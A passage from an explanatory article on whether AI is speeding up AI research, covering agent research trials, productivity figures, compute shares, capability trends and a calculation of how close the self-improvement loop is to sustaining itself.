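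Both companies were measuring their own products, and an independent test gave a less favourable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, but the results are consistent with the concern that AI can carry out research before it can judge what good research is.

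Benchmarks show the same unevenness. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the companies' own reports, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared Claude with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

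AI can do a larger share of the work without speeding it up. In a METR trial in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. In METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, people reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In April, Anthropic's researchers reported that it made them about four times as productive. The number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

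The trend is clearly upwards, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Most of these figures are people's impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since AI can write a lot of code that people wouldn't have bothered to write.

Companies' use of their computing power is stronger evidence. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Those chips could have run experiments instead, so OpenAI evidently expects more value from the coding than it did before. The 100-fold growth doesn't imply that research has become 100 times, or even twice, as productive.

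If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, AI should be improving faster. Epoch AI's data to September 2026 show the best score on its Capabilities Index rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam also argued that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on real research tasks from the company. The steady trend is hard to reconcile with AI already driving most of its own improvement, though AI may still have helped, because progress might otherwise have slowed.

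### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues combined these measurements with the growth model to estimate the loop's strength. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index, on which each further point takes roughly 15% more computing power or an equivalent improvement in software. If r is 1, a 15% improvement in software takes about 15% more research effort, so the loop sustains itself if an AI that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

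To estimate the real figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, their productivity has risen by an average of 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

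Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger. The first half of that conclusion depends heavily on r:

| r | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 8% |

If r is 2, the upper end of Eth and Davidson's range, a gain of 9% per point is already enough. The threshold would also fall below 9% using the estimate that software improves tenfold a year. Other corrections make self-sustaining improvement less likely. If AI has made researchers only twice as productive, the gain is 4% per point, which is too little on any row of the table. The fourfold figure also describes people's own tasks, and research as a whole speeds up less because it needs computing power too. If companies now use far more AI labour than they did when researchers estimated software progress,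 research effort has been growing faster than the calculation assumes, and r would be lower. On balance the evidence favours their verdict, because the calculation already uses a generous estimate of how much AI helps.

The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over all 16 points would not show. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the latest few points may likewise have done more than the earlier ones. Suppose the first eight points made researchers 1.3 times as productive as they were at the start, and the next eight raised that to four times. The gain would then have been 3% per point in the first half and 15% in the second, right at the threshold for r = 1. No published data show how the gain was distributed across the points.

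Forecasters disagree about what comes next, partly because they are forecasting different things. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because an AI could build its successor unaided even if progress did not speed up.

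AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their software is improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The first two would give a much better estimate of r, and the third would help show how much each new model adds to research.
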